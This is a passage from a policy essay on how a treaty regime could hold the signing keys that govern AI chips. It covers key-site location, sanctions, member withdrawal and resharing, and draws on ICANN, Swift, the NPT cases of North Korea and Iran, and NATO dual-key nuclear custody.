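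That was a narrow view of its task, because ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* says the review covers whether the contract still meets customers' needs and whether to consider amendments. The Board approved the team's four recommendations in September 2025, none of which concerned location. ICANN has since begun work on two comments from the report. These are probably the two that ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) had promised to pass on, one of which was about the HSMs. In December 2025, Foley (2025) announced in *KSK Ceremony 61* that the April 2026 ceremony would be held in Virginia, as usual.

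Founders of a chip regime would probably also choose their first site in a hurry, and the choice could easily become permanent. The treaty could set a date for reconsidering the site and specify who may demand a move. The need to move could arise suddenly. In March 2026, the lawyer Michael Palage warned in CircleID's *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?* that a quarrel over the servers that publish the root zone might provoke a presidential order seeking to take back control of the function. He was speculating, and others sharply disputed his argument, but an organization with treaty immunities would have a better defence against such an order.

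### Three countries, one Californian operator

Packet Clearing House, a nonprofit that signs domain names on behalf of national registries, copied ICANN's physical security but put its sites in Singapore, Switzerland and the United States to improve the system's political and legal security (Packet Clearing House, *Backgrounder*, 2011). It chose Singapore partly for its stability and political neutrality. A university hosted the Singapore site on behalf of a government agency, the national research network hosted the Swiss one, and a commercial data-centre company hosted the American one. The system compared every signature across the three sites. By February 2024 the organization managed keys for 28 countries and planned a fourth site in Montevideo (Packet Clearing House, 2024).

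Packet Clearing House's signing sites are mostly copies of one another. According to its *DNSSEC Practice Statement*, updated in June 2024, Singapore and San Jose each have a complete set of the critical offline equipment for the most important keys, while Zurich and San Jose do the everyday signing online. The service can therefore survive losing the sites in one country, but a government that got into one of the two offline sites and defeated its hardware security module (HSM) could use the keys without the other site. Comparing signatures would expose an error or a false signature in the normal process, but it would not stop a thief who signed something elsewhere and never submitted it for comparison.

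The organization is also based in Berkeley, California, so a US court could order its managers to act wherever the HSMs were. For stored data, the CLOUD Act of 2018 already obliges American providers to hand over what they control, even if they keep it abroad. If an oversight body used one company to run five sites in five countries, that company's home government would have a route to all five keys. The fourth row of the counting table holds only if a different organization, under a different government, runs each site.

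### What Swift gained by moving data to Switzerland

Swift is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In the early 2000s it kept a full copy of every message for 124 days at each of two centres, one in the European Union and one in the United States. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed messages held at the American centre. Swift negotiated some limits on access and complied. The public learned of the programme from newspapers in 2006.

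Belgium's privacy commission found that Swift had broken data-protection rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law* reported. Swift replied that its US branch had received lawful and mandatory subpoenas. According to Swift's *Urges solution at EU-US governmental levels*, the commission accepted that the company was caught between conflicting Belgian and American laws. Without immunity, staff at an international key site could face the same problem, with one government ordering them to sign and another forbidding it.

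In 2007 Swift announced that it would redesign its network, partly to allay the privacy concerns. Swift's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones* describes separate European and transatlantic zones, with a new centre in Europe to back up both. Swift put the centre in Switzerland, and since early 2010 messages within Europe have not gone to the United States. Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French judge who had examined the American programme for the European Commission, warned that the move might seriously weaken that programme (Agence Europe, *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem*, 2009).

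The move did mean that the United States now needs European cooperation to get data from Swift's centre in the EU. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an interim agreement on access, and for some months the Treasury could not obtain the new intra-European messages. Under a revised agreement that took effect that August, Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request. Swift is still subject to binding requests for data held at the centre.

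Moving its data did not protect Swift from other kinds of pressure. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran over the EU's opposition and warned that Swift could be sanctioned too, and in November 2018 Swift suspended several Iranian banks. An oversight body that kept its keys beyond the reach of a government's courts could likewise still depend on that government's goodwill.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

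The International Criminal Court in The Hague has inviolable premises under an agreement with the Netherlands, and its judges have immunity for their official acts. In February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions on the court's staff over its investigations of American and Israeli personnel. The United States, which is not a member of the court, was able to disrupt its work without entering the premises.

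The United States first sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, and that his British bank accounts were blocked. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected. By the end of the year, the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a French hotel. Because they need access to dollars, some European banks also turn sanctioned people away.

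The court prepared for worse. Reuters reported in September that the court had paid salaries for the rest of 2025 in advance, in case sanctions on the whole institution cut it off from its bank. In October the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

The people who run an offline hardware security module (HSM) are more exposed to sanctions than the device itself. The HSM works without Microsoft's services, and no sanctions order can make it sign, but its staff need salaries, flights and email. A single order can name custodians from any number of countries at once. If international staff ran one neutral site, enough resignations would make all five keys unusable. National officials would be harder to force out, because their own governments pay them.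 For example, Li Shangfu became China's defence minister in 2023 while under American sanctions.

Sanctions could also prevent a manufacturer from supplying spare HSMs or security patches. If no company supplied HSMs to more than two of the five approvers, as suggested earlier, a manufacturer's home government could disrupt at most two keys this way. That could delay a change but not block an extension.

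### Keys at home, records abroad

Keeping keys at home protects best against host countries and sanctions, but it gives the other approvers the least chance to notice if a government secretly extends the old rules. Their observers might notice this at a shared site.

Neutral sites could be useful for keeping records instead of keys. The approvers might place a logging machine in each of four neutral states. Each machine would countersign and publish every update that had enough approvers' signatures, unless it conflicted with one already in its log. Chips would accept an update only if three of the four machines had countersigned it. A host that seized one machine could not write rules, because chips would still require the approvers' signatures. It also could not stop updates, because the other three machines could countersign them. Getting two conflicting updates accepted would require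 corrupting at least two machines, because any two groups of three machines out of four share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2.

The approvers would want backups of their keys outside their own capitals. If all five chose Switzerland, the Swiss government could seize every backup, so no country should host more than two. Each approver could also encrypt its backup and divide the decryption key among several of its embassies, so that a host that seized the backup could not use it.

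Adding the logging machines would let any two of their hosts block every update, including extensions, so the approvers should not choose two hosts from the same alliance or two that depend on the same great power. The cost would be modest, since Packet Clearing House built each of its 2011 sites, rooms of two metres by three, for less than $1 million.

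## When a member leaves the treaty or stops cooperating

A shared governance key may have to keep working after some members leave the treaty or stop cooperating. A member can withdraw lawfully after giving notice, or the others can expel it. It can also stay in the treaty but refuse to sign, or hold on to key shares and devices that it has no right to keep. These events are legally different, but a chip only checks whether a file carries enough valid signatures from the keys on its list. Until someone changes that list, a state that has left can still make valid signatures, and an expelled state can still block a decision that requires unanimity by not signing.

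### What treaty law allows

The default rules for leaving a treaty are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, which the United States has never ratified but largely accepts as customary law. A state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then it must give at least twelve months' notice. The state can revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state must leave all of it, so it cannot withdraw from inspections while keeping its vote.

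Once a withdrawal takes effect, the state no longer has to carry out the treaty, but rights, obligations and legal situations that the treaty has already created survive. This rule is hard to apply to AI chips, because the state's chips would enforce the same limits immediately after the withdrawal as before it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that counts as a surviving legal situation, so the treaty would have to settle the question.

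The Convention has no general rule on expulsion. Its closest rule covers material breach, which means repudiating the treaty unlawfully or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties can then suspend or end the treaty between themselves and the offender, but only unanimously, so in a group of five, any one of the other four can block the action. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret training run might, any party other than the offender may suspend the treaty for itself. Under a shared ruleset, this right would have little practical effect, because the suspending party's chips would still enforce the rules.

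The default procedure is also slow. A party that wants to act must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If a chip's rules last three months, they could expire before that wait ends. If a party objects and the dispute isn't resolved within a year, any party to it can start conciliation.

A treaty can set its own procedure for a member's departure. Russia announced on 15 March 2022 that it was leaving the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, and the other members expelled it the next day, but Russia remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights for another six months.

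The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, has a short exit clause in Article X. Its main conditions, quoted in the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, are that a state must give three months' notice to all other parties and the Security Council, and identify the extraordinary events that it believes have jeopardized its supreme interests.

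North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. Neither the parties as a group, nor the three governments that keep the treaty's records, nor the Security Council issued an agreed statement on whether this was valid. Diplomats can leave a state's membership unresolved for decades, but a chip's list must either include that state's key or omit it.

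In June 1994 North Korea left the IAEA but not the NPT. It said that it no longer had to admit inspectors, while the IAEA maintained that the safeguards agreement was still binding. Safeguards agreements of this kind last only as long as the state is a party to the NPT, so the duty to accept inspections can end just when the other parties most want to know what the state is doing.

### New shares do not cancel old ones

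If the approvers share one threshold key, they can respond to a departure by resharing, which means issuing new shares of the same private key to a new set of holders. In the earlier example, the key was 7, any three of five approvers could use it, and their shares lay on the curve f(x) = 7 + 2x + x², with all arithmetic modulo 17. Suppose approver 5 leaves. The other four can issue new shares without assembling the key:

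1. Each picks a random curve whose secret is 0 and sends the other three a point on it. Nobody sends approver 5 anything.
2. Each publishes commitments to its curve, as in distributed key generation. The commitment to the secret must be 1, because any number raised to the power 0 is 1, so a cheat who tried to change the key would be caught at once.
3. Each adds the four points it now has, including the one from its own curve, to its old share.

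If the four curves add up to −x + 2x², the new shares lie on g(x) = 7 + x + 3x². The secret is still 7 because the approvers added only zero to it, so the public key in the chips stays the same.

| Approver | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| 5 (left) | 8 | – | – |

Approver 5's old share is useless with the new ones. Suppose a thief steals the new shares of approvers 1 and 2, which are 11 and 4, and combines them with approver 5's old share, 8. The weights for approvers 1, 2 and 5 are 11, 4 and 3, so the sum is 11 × 11 + 4 × 4 + 3 × 8 = 161, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. The key is 7, so chips would reject anything signed with 8.

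But suppose approvers 1 and 2 never deleted their old shares, perhaps because a backup remained in a vault. Then combining the old shares gives 11 × 10 + 4 × 15 + 3 × 8 = 194, which becomes 7. Three old shares still reconstruct the governance key, however many times the members have reshared it since.

This matters more as more members leave. If approvers 4 and 3 also leave over the next few years, and all three former members kept their first shares, they can sign anything without any remaining member's help. No member can prove that it has deleted every copy of its share, and even a share locked inside an HSM needs backups.

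So the members must choose between trusting that the old shares were deleted and replacing the key on every chip. Trusting deletion takes no extra work and may be reasonable after one friendly departure, since the leaver would need old shares from two other approvers. Only replacing the key fully solves the problem, but it is slow. ICANN published its latest root key 21 months before using it, even though its users could install it by hand. Anybody with three old shares could also sign a rival replacement, so after a hostile departure the members would want to finish replacing the key before the leaver found partners.

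Resharing also fails for a key that needs all five shares if the departing member refuses to help. The remaining four cannot sign, and they cannot lower the quorum because that takes as many old shares as signing does, so the key becomes unusable.

With multi-signature, there is no shared secret that a departing member can take. The remaining members delete its public key from the list, and chips that have loaded the new list stop counting its signature. Chips that have not loaded the new list still accept the signature, so short expiry dates help here too.

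### What each voting rule does when one of five leaves

Until the members change the list, the chips still count to the old quorum, out of a smaller number of willing signers.

| Rule | What is left after one departure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change needs 5 of 5 | 4 signatures | No change is possible |
| Change needs 4 of 5 | 4 signatures | Each remaining member gains a veto |
| Change needs 3 of 5 | 4 signatures | Two refusals block a change, down from three |
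| Change needs 7 of 9 votes, and a great power with three votes leaves | 6 votes | No change is possible |
| Change needs 7 of 9 votes, and a member with one vote leaves | 8 votes | Two votes block a change, down from three |
| Lifetime extension needs 3 of 5 | 4 signatures | Two refusals block an extension, down from three |

A member's departure causes the most trouble under the unanimous rule that Aarne and Petrie prefer. Changing the list of approvers also requires all five signatures, so the departing member would have to sign its own removal. A friendly government might do so as part of a settlement, but an unfriendly one could demand something in return.

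The approvers could avoid this if all five signed a set of five removal files on the day the treaty starts. Each file would delete one state from the list and set new quorums for the other four. A removal file would take effect on a chip only after the chip received a trigger. For a lawful withdrawal, the trigger would be the departing state's signed notice, once the notice period had ended. For an expulsion, it could be the signatures of the other four states and an independent tribunal.

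A state that goes silent is harder to deal with. The chips could treat an approver as absent if it had signed nothing for six months, but then the other four could block the fifth's messages from reaching their own chips and declare it absent. To prevent that, the chips could also require confirmation from three of the four neutral logging machines proposed earlier that the state had published nothing.

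A government that refuses to sign a bad rule is using a veto it bargained for, and nobody should be able to remove that government for doing so. Silence is different from a veto, and the treaty can tell them apart by requiring a written answer to every request, even if the answer is no.

With four approvers, any threshold for extensions also lets two of them either block an extension or secretly prolong the old rules. The members may therefore want a fifth approver quickly, and a candidate who knew this would demand better terms.

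### The chips left behind

A lifetime extension is an ordinary file that any data centre can load. If the remaining members keep extending the current rules, chips on the leaver's soil can go on running under them. The trouble starts when the members adopt new rules and let the old ones expire. The treaty would have to choose between these outcomes:

| When the rules on the leaver's chips expire | What it means for the leaver | What it means for the others |
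|---|---|---|
| The chips stop | It loses its data centres, including those that hospitals and banks use | Strong protection, but few states would join on these terms |
| The chips fall back on a permanently approved baseline | It keeps ordinary uses and loses frontier research | Good protection, if the baseline works |
| The old rules continue | It keeps what it had when it left | Old limits get weaker as algorithms improve |
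| The chips become free | It loses nothing | The rules bind only states that want them |

Continuing the old rules seems the fairest default. The removal file could exclude chips on the leaver's soil, which would then keep the old list of five signers. Tightening or loosening the rules there would require signatures from both the leaver and its former partners. Three of the original five could still sign extensions. Each extension would have to name the chips it covers, or data centres elsewhere could use it to avoid the newer rules.

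This would also make expulsion easier to accept. Without it, four approvers could expel the fifth and then write whatever rules they liked for its data centres, so the fifth's veto would not protect it.

If the members wanted to stop the leaver's chips, they would need a way to single them out, such as a licence for each device. Aarne and Petrie discuss refusing such licences to chips that a government reports missing, and the same method would work on chips in a particular country. They also describe a region lock, in which a chip shuts down if it cannot confirm that it is close enough to an authorized server. Members could withdraw authorization from the servers in the leaver's territory, but that would stop every chip there, including those belonging to other members' companies.

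A member that leaves the treaty still has its chips, whatever their firmware does. Once inspectors have gone, its engineers can work on the tamper-protected enclosures for as long as they want, and nobody outside will see the ones they break. The remaining members should probably assume that some of the chips will be free of the treaty's controls within a year or so. Expiry dates still help, because the departing member has to defeat the protection on each chip separately unless it finds a flaw that works on all of them.

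The member could also try to build unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and suggest that states could deliberately spread production so that none ever does. That would make leaving much harder, but it would also give any government that hoped to make its own chips a reason not to join.

Nuclear suppliers have faced a similar problem with reactors and fuel. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged them to reserve a right to demand the return of what they had sold if the buyer left its safeguards agreement. Chip exporters could write the same condition into their contracts, although a state that has left the treaty in anger is unlikely to return the chips.

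### North Korea: from a letter to cut seals in nine days

In 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Nyongbyon under a deal with the United States. The IAEA kept seals and cameras there, and its inspectors were always present. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how this arrangement ended.

- On 12 December 2002, North Korea wrote that it was lifting the freeze. It asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and said it would otherwise act on its own.
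- The IAEA proposed a meeting of experts and asked for time to work out which devices had to stay.
- On 21 December, North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor and disabled surveillance equipment. The next day it did the same at the pond that held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods.
- By 24 December, it had also cut seals at the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant, which can separate plutonium from spent fuel.
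- On 27 December, it told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to go on 31 December.

The seals and cameras worked as intended, and everybody knew within hours that North Korea had broken them. According to an IAEA account, the inspectors brought home the cut seals and the recordings from 15 cameras that the North Koreans had covered and turned to the wall. But the agency could no longer verify that the plutonium was still there, and in October 2006 North Korea announced its first nuclear test.

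North Korea cut the IAEA's seals on its nuclear facilities in December 2002, while it was still a party to the NPT, and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. A notice period would not have protected anyone, because North Korea stopped cooperating before it withdrew. A chip treaty that relied on twelve months' notice would face the same risk. The most important clauses are those that still work when a member breaks the treaty before giving notice.

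### Iran: a member that stays and refuses

Iran remains in the NPT. Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six other countries, it accepted an unusually intrusive system of cameras, seals and daily inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019.

In February 2021 Iran stopped sharing the additional monitoring data it had agreed to provide under the deal. By an unusual arrangement with the IAEA, the cameras kept recording, but the recordings stayed in Iran. Iran would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions within three months, and would erase them otherwise. Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement by a month. In September 2021, after it had lapsed, they agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and replace the memory cards, which would stay in Iran under both parties' seals.

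In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticized Iran over undeclared nuclear material, and Iran had 27 of the agency's cameras removed. The agency never got the recordings. It later concluded that it could not reconstruct how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran had built in the meantime.

AI chips could support a better version of this arrangement. Petrie and Aarne describe a system that takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random moments and stores their hashes in secure hardware, while the owner keeps the snapshots. In a later audit, the owner must produce snapshots that match the hashes. A state that suspended cooperation could therefore keep its secrets at home and still prove afterwards what its chips had done. It could not alter the record undetected, but it could destroy it, and until the audit the other states would know no more than the IAEA did.

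Iran has not let inspectors back into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In November 2026, Iran said it could not discuss inspections under threat of attack but remained committed to resuming them when conditions allow, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026). The IAEA still cannot verify what has happened to Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

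The IAEA's board declared Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, according to CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026). Rules that last three months would have expired four times between those two votes. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any action by the Security Council. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reports that in late November an Iranian parliamentary committee chairman said several bills on leaving the NPT were ready and awaiting the leadership's decision.

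Iran says it stopped cooperating because another party broke its promises and then attacked it, and a chip treaty should address that complaint too. A member whose data centres had been bombed would be unlikely to keep telling the others where its chips were. The treaty could let such a member suspend visits for a limited time without losing its vote, provided it kept the records.

### Two British exits

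Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it was leaving both the European Union and Euratom. Euratom's inspectors kept working in British nuclear plants until the end of 2020. In those 45 months, Britain set up its own inspectorate and signed new agreements with the IAEA, so inspections never lapsed.

Under the withdrawal agreement, Britain also took ownership of Euratom's safeguards equipment on its territory and paid the EU the book value. That would be a sensible rule for cameras, instruments and buildings at a chip regime's sites, once the owner has erased any keys inside, but a very bad one for another approver's HSM. The exit went smoothly largely because both sides wanted the inspections to continue, which is when a notice period is most useful.

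Britain's exit from part of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, was less friendly. Galileo has an open signal that anyone can use and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, for armed forces, police and other authorized users. British companies had helped to build the system. The EU decided that Britain, as a non-member, could not take part in the secure side of the programme on the old terms, under rules that Britain had helped to write. It moved a backup security centre from England to Spain. In late 2018 Britain announced that its armed forces would not rely on Galileo, and Britain lost access to the encrypted service when the Brexit transition period ended in 2020.

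The EU did not need Britain's consent or the return of any equipment to cut off its access to Galileo's encrypted signal, because receivers need current keys to use it and the EU controls who gets them. Licences for AI chips would give the remaining treaty members the same power over a former member. Britain lost mostly money and pride, because it could still use the encrypted signal of the American GPS. A state whose chips all depended on its former partners' signatures would have no such alternative, and its past payments would not entitle it to anything unless the treaty said so.

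### Clauses for the treaty

The chips could carry out some of the exit rules themselves if the approvers signed the necessary files in advance. The periods below are suggestions.

1. *Removal.* Before the first chip ships, every approver signs a removal file for each member. After any departure, the remaining members sign a new set.
2. *Notice.* A member may leave twelve months after sending the others a signed notice. It may cancel the notice, but if it gives notice again, the twelve months start from the beginning.
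3. *Silence.* A member must answer every request for a signature within 14 days, and may answer no. If it publishes nothing for six months, and the logging machines confirm this, the others may remove it.
4. *Expulsion.* The other members may expel a member if they all agree and an independent tribunal finds a material breach. A refusal to sign is never a breach.
5. *Chips left behind.* Chips on a former member's soil keep the rules in force when it left. The others extend those rules for as long as it admits inspectors. If it stops, the chips fall back on the baseline.
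6. *Seizure.* If a government seizes another member's HSM, chips stop accepting that device's key as soon as its owner signs a cancellation with its registered spare. The owner keeps its vote.

Other clauses would depend on governments keeping their word:

7. *Old keys.* A leaver destroys its key shares and backups in front of witnesses. The others replace any shared key anyway, within two years.
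8. *Equipment.* A leaver returns other members' HSMs and logging machines unopened. It may buy cameras and buildings at book value after their owners have erased all keys.
9. *Foreign chips.* Companies from other members have 90 days to remove their chips from the leaver's territory.
10. *Secrets.* A leaver keeps confidential the source code and unpatched flaws that it saw as a reviewer. The others continue to send it security patches for the chips it still has.
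11. *Inspections.* The duty to admit inspectors to data centres with treaty chips continues for as long as those chips run, whether or not the state is still a member.
12. *Return.* A former member may rejoin if the others agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that has broken the rules could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust.

The expulsion clause would be the hardest to negotiate, because a great power that insists on a veto over the rules will also want one over its own removal. If it gets that veto, the others could not expel it for staying in the treaty while refusing every request and admitting no inspectors. They could still extend the old rules by majority vote, which would keep the chips running while they negotiated. They could also build the next generation of chips with a different list of keys.

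## NATO's dual-key weapons: two governments controlling one device

In the late 1950s the United States began placing nuclear weapons with the armed forces of its NATO allies. American law did not let it give up custody of them, and the host governments did not want anyone to start a nuclear war from their soil without asking them. Each side therefore wanted to be able to stop the other from using the weapons. The resulting arrangement has the longest record of any precedent for joint custody of a dangerous device, although the two governments shared less control than "dual key" suggests.

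### Two keys on a Thor missile

Thor was an American ballistic missile with a range of 1,500 miles. By April 1960 Britain's Royal Air Force had 60 of them at bases in England. The UK government's (1958) agreement with the United States made launching them "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". The United States transferred the missiles to Britain and supplied the warheads separately.

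Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, describe how a launch would have worked:

1. The order travelled down two separate chains of command, one from the British Air Ministry and one from the American bomber headquarters. Both ended at the missile squadron.
2. The RAF crew checked the equipment, raised the missile and fuelled it. They could pause eight minutes before launch, with the missile upright but empty, or two minutes before, with its tanks full.
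3. Once authenticated codes had arrived, a British and an American officer turned separate keys. The British key started the launch sequence, and the American key armed the warhead.

The British key launched the missile and the American key armed its warhead, so launching an armed missile required both.

American officers had custody of the warheads, which were originally going to be stored away from the missiles. Fitting them would then have taken 24 to 57 hours, depending on where they were stored, but British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. With the warheads already fitted, the missiles could be ready in 15 minutes. In May 1960 the two governments decided to fit them, and from then on American custody consisted of one officer with a key. A memo to the US secretary of state noted that this was absurd, because if holding one of two keys gave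 the United States exclusive custody, Britain could claim exclusive custody too.

The keys were also less independent than they looked. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers then corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another RAF officer recalled that finding ways around dual control was "a game we all played", apparently to improve it.

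Twigge and Scott think it might just have been possible for a British crew to arm its missiles without American consent. They find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American serviceman took part in a launch.

### Jupiters, and bombs on allied aircraft

The United States also deployed 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. They were under the command of NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, who needed approval from both the American and host governments to launch them. Turkey was to own its missiles, while the United States owned the warheads. Bernstein calls this arrangement cumbersome in *Cuban Missile Crisis*.

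For aircraft, the host supplied the plane and the pilot, and the United States supplied the bomb. There was no second key.

| Weapon | What the host controlled | What the United States controlled | What kept the host from acting alone in 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | Missile, crew and launch key | Warhead and arming key | One officer with a key |
| Jupiter | Missile and one key | Warhead and the other key | One officer with a key |
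| Bomb on an allied aircraft | Aircraft and pilot | Bomb | An armed guard |

Custody could be stricter for weapons that didn't need to be fired quickly. With short-range rockets, for example, an American could keep the arming plug, without which the warhead would not explode, until the order to fire arrived. Thor and Jupiter missiles and aircraft on alert had to be ready too quickly for that. Ten-minute updates to the rules on AI chips would force a similar choice between speed and strict custody.

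Some American officials doubted that a key would be enough if an ally's government changed. Henry Owen of the State Department warned in 1959 that Jupiter missiles would give Turkey lasting power to start a general war "in haste or error". In May 1960 the Turkish army overthrew the government. Congressional staff later said that NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, had twice almost ordered the weapons out of the country. Norstad replied that his headquarters had only made a routine check of its evacuation plans, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019).

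### What the congressmen found

In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected 15 nuclear weapon sites in eight allied countries. On some runways they found allied fighter-bombers on alert with complete American bombs attached.

Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. Years later he recalled asking a young American guard at a base in West Germany what he would do if the German pilots ran to their aircraft without authorization. The guard was not sure, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs, according to Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*. In another version, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos*, a pilot is already in the cockpit and the aircraft is German or Turkish, with the caveat that the exact details are hazy.

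The main point has support beyond Agnew's memory. In September 1962, Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, told General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take over from Norstad, that the United States had "just a token custody" of weapons in allied hands. Holifield was speaking in a closed session (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962), so he had little reason to exaggerate for the public.

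The committee also objected on legal grounds. The Atomic Energy Act barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. Officials preferred the term "custody", which does not appear in the Act. NATO's military headquarters defined it as enough control that taking a weapon without permission would require an act of force, but did not specify how much force, so one guard with a rifle arguably met the definition. Senator Clinton Anderson thought that loading a bomb onto an allied aircraft already created joint custody. Holifield thought the United States lost custody when the aircraft took off, and the Defense and State Departments thought the United States never lost it. A treaty that provided for "joint control" of a governance key, without specifying who had physical access to what, would invite the same dispute.

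### A lock with an American code

Agnew suggested an electronic lock whose master control would stay with the Americans. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the lock was meant to guard against the seizure of a weapon or "a Colonel's Revolt". Engineers called the device a permissive action link. President Kennedy halted new deployments for allied forces until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive.

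The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (6 June 1962) committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those in American units. An attached memo by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described five options, the cheapest of which covered only the Jupiter missiles and the bombs on alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the broadest, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

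The recommended lock was an electromechanical device that kept a bomb or warhead from working until it received a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so they would temporarily get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Commanders could keep the numbers at any level, from a distant headquarters down to the American officer beside the weapon. In that last case, Wiesner noted, both the weapon's readiness to fire and the control over it would be the same as before. How much control the lock gave the president therefore depended on the rules for handing out the numbers.

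Wiesner thought the locks would probably stop a mentally disturbed individual and would certainly deter troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis. But the locks could not guarantee that a foreign government would be unable to use a captured weapon. That guarantee would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Designers of tamper-protected enclosures for AI chips have reached much the same conclusion.

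Lemnitzer worried about the opposite failure, in which a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications and left American troops with weapons that did not work. He had some reason to worry, since the inspectors had found one base relying on local commercial telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. The committee, which had pushed for the locks, thought they were unnecessary on weapons entirely in American hands.

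Under dual key, each government held a physical part of the launch mechanism. With coded locks, the United States alone could make the weapon usable, and the host, which had no code of its own, could only refuse to deliver it. A second code would surely have been possible, but the locks were meant to protect American control, and a code for the host would not have served that purpose.

Italy had asked for more, wanting "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory. According to a cable from the American embassy in Rome, signed Reinhardt, Norstad was willing to reach a "consent for use" agreement. But such an agreement would have been only a promise, because if the United States had moved a bomb from an Italian aircraft to an American one, no lock would have prevented it from using the bomb without Italy's consent.

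The Thors never received coded locks. Britain took the last of them out of service in August 1963.

### The bombs in Europe today

The aircraft version has outlasted the missiles. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey host American B61 bombs, about 100 by outside estimates. The United States normally keeps them in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, whereas in 1960 loaded aircraft stood on runways. The current model, the B61-12, has a guided tail and a selectable yield of up to about 50 kilotons. The United States finished producing it at the end of 2024, and in January 2025 the head of its nuclear weapons agency said the new bombs were fully deployed abroad.

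According to NATO, a nuclear mission needs explicit approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France, and authorization from the American president and the British prime minister. The bomb's lock checks only for the American code. The other approvals are political commitments, and the host government can also keep its pilots on the ground.

Britain hosted American nuclear weapons from 1954 to 2006, according to the Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom nuclear weapon command control and communications*. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters, which can carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb, and join NATO's aircraft mission. The following month a military transport flew from an American nuclear weapons base in New Mexico to Lakenheath in eastern England. Independent analysts concluded that it had probably brought bombs, but neither government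 would confirm this.

Britain will command its own nuclear missiles on submarines and have a second nuclear force that it can only decline to use. It will not regain anything like the key it held for the Thor missiles.

### A real veto, or something to show the public?

The case that the host government had a real veto is strongest for the Thor missile. Britain owned the missiles, its airmen did nearly all the work, and none could be launched without a British officer's key. To keep it that way, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan asked Eisenhower, two days before the expected signing, to delete a clause under which Americans would have crewed the first squadron if the RAF had not finished its training. A government whose veto depends on its own people operating the equipment loses that veto if someone else operates it.

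The American veto was real too, at least when American officers had clear orders. In October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis became public, Kennedy had new orders sent to the Americans at the Jupiter bases in Turkey. The History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* recounts that they were not to fire at the Soviet Union, even if it attacked them in response to American action over Cuba. Turkey might have wanted to fire back when the United States had already decided not to.

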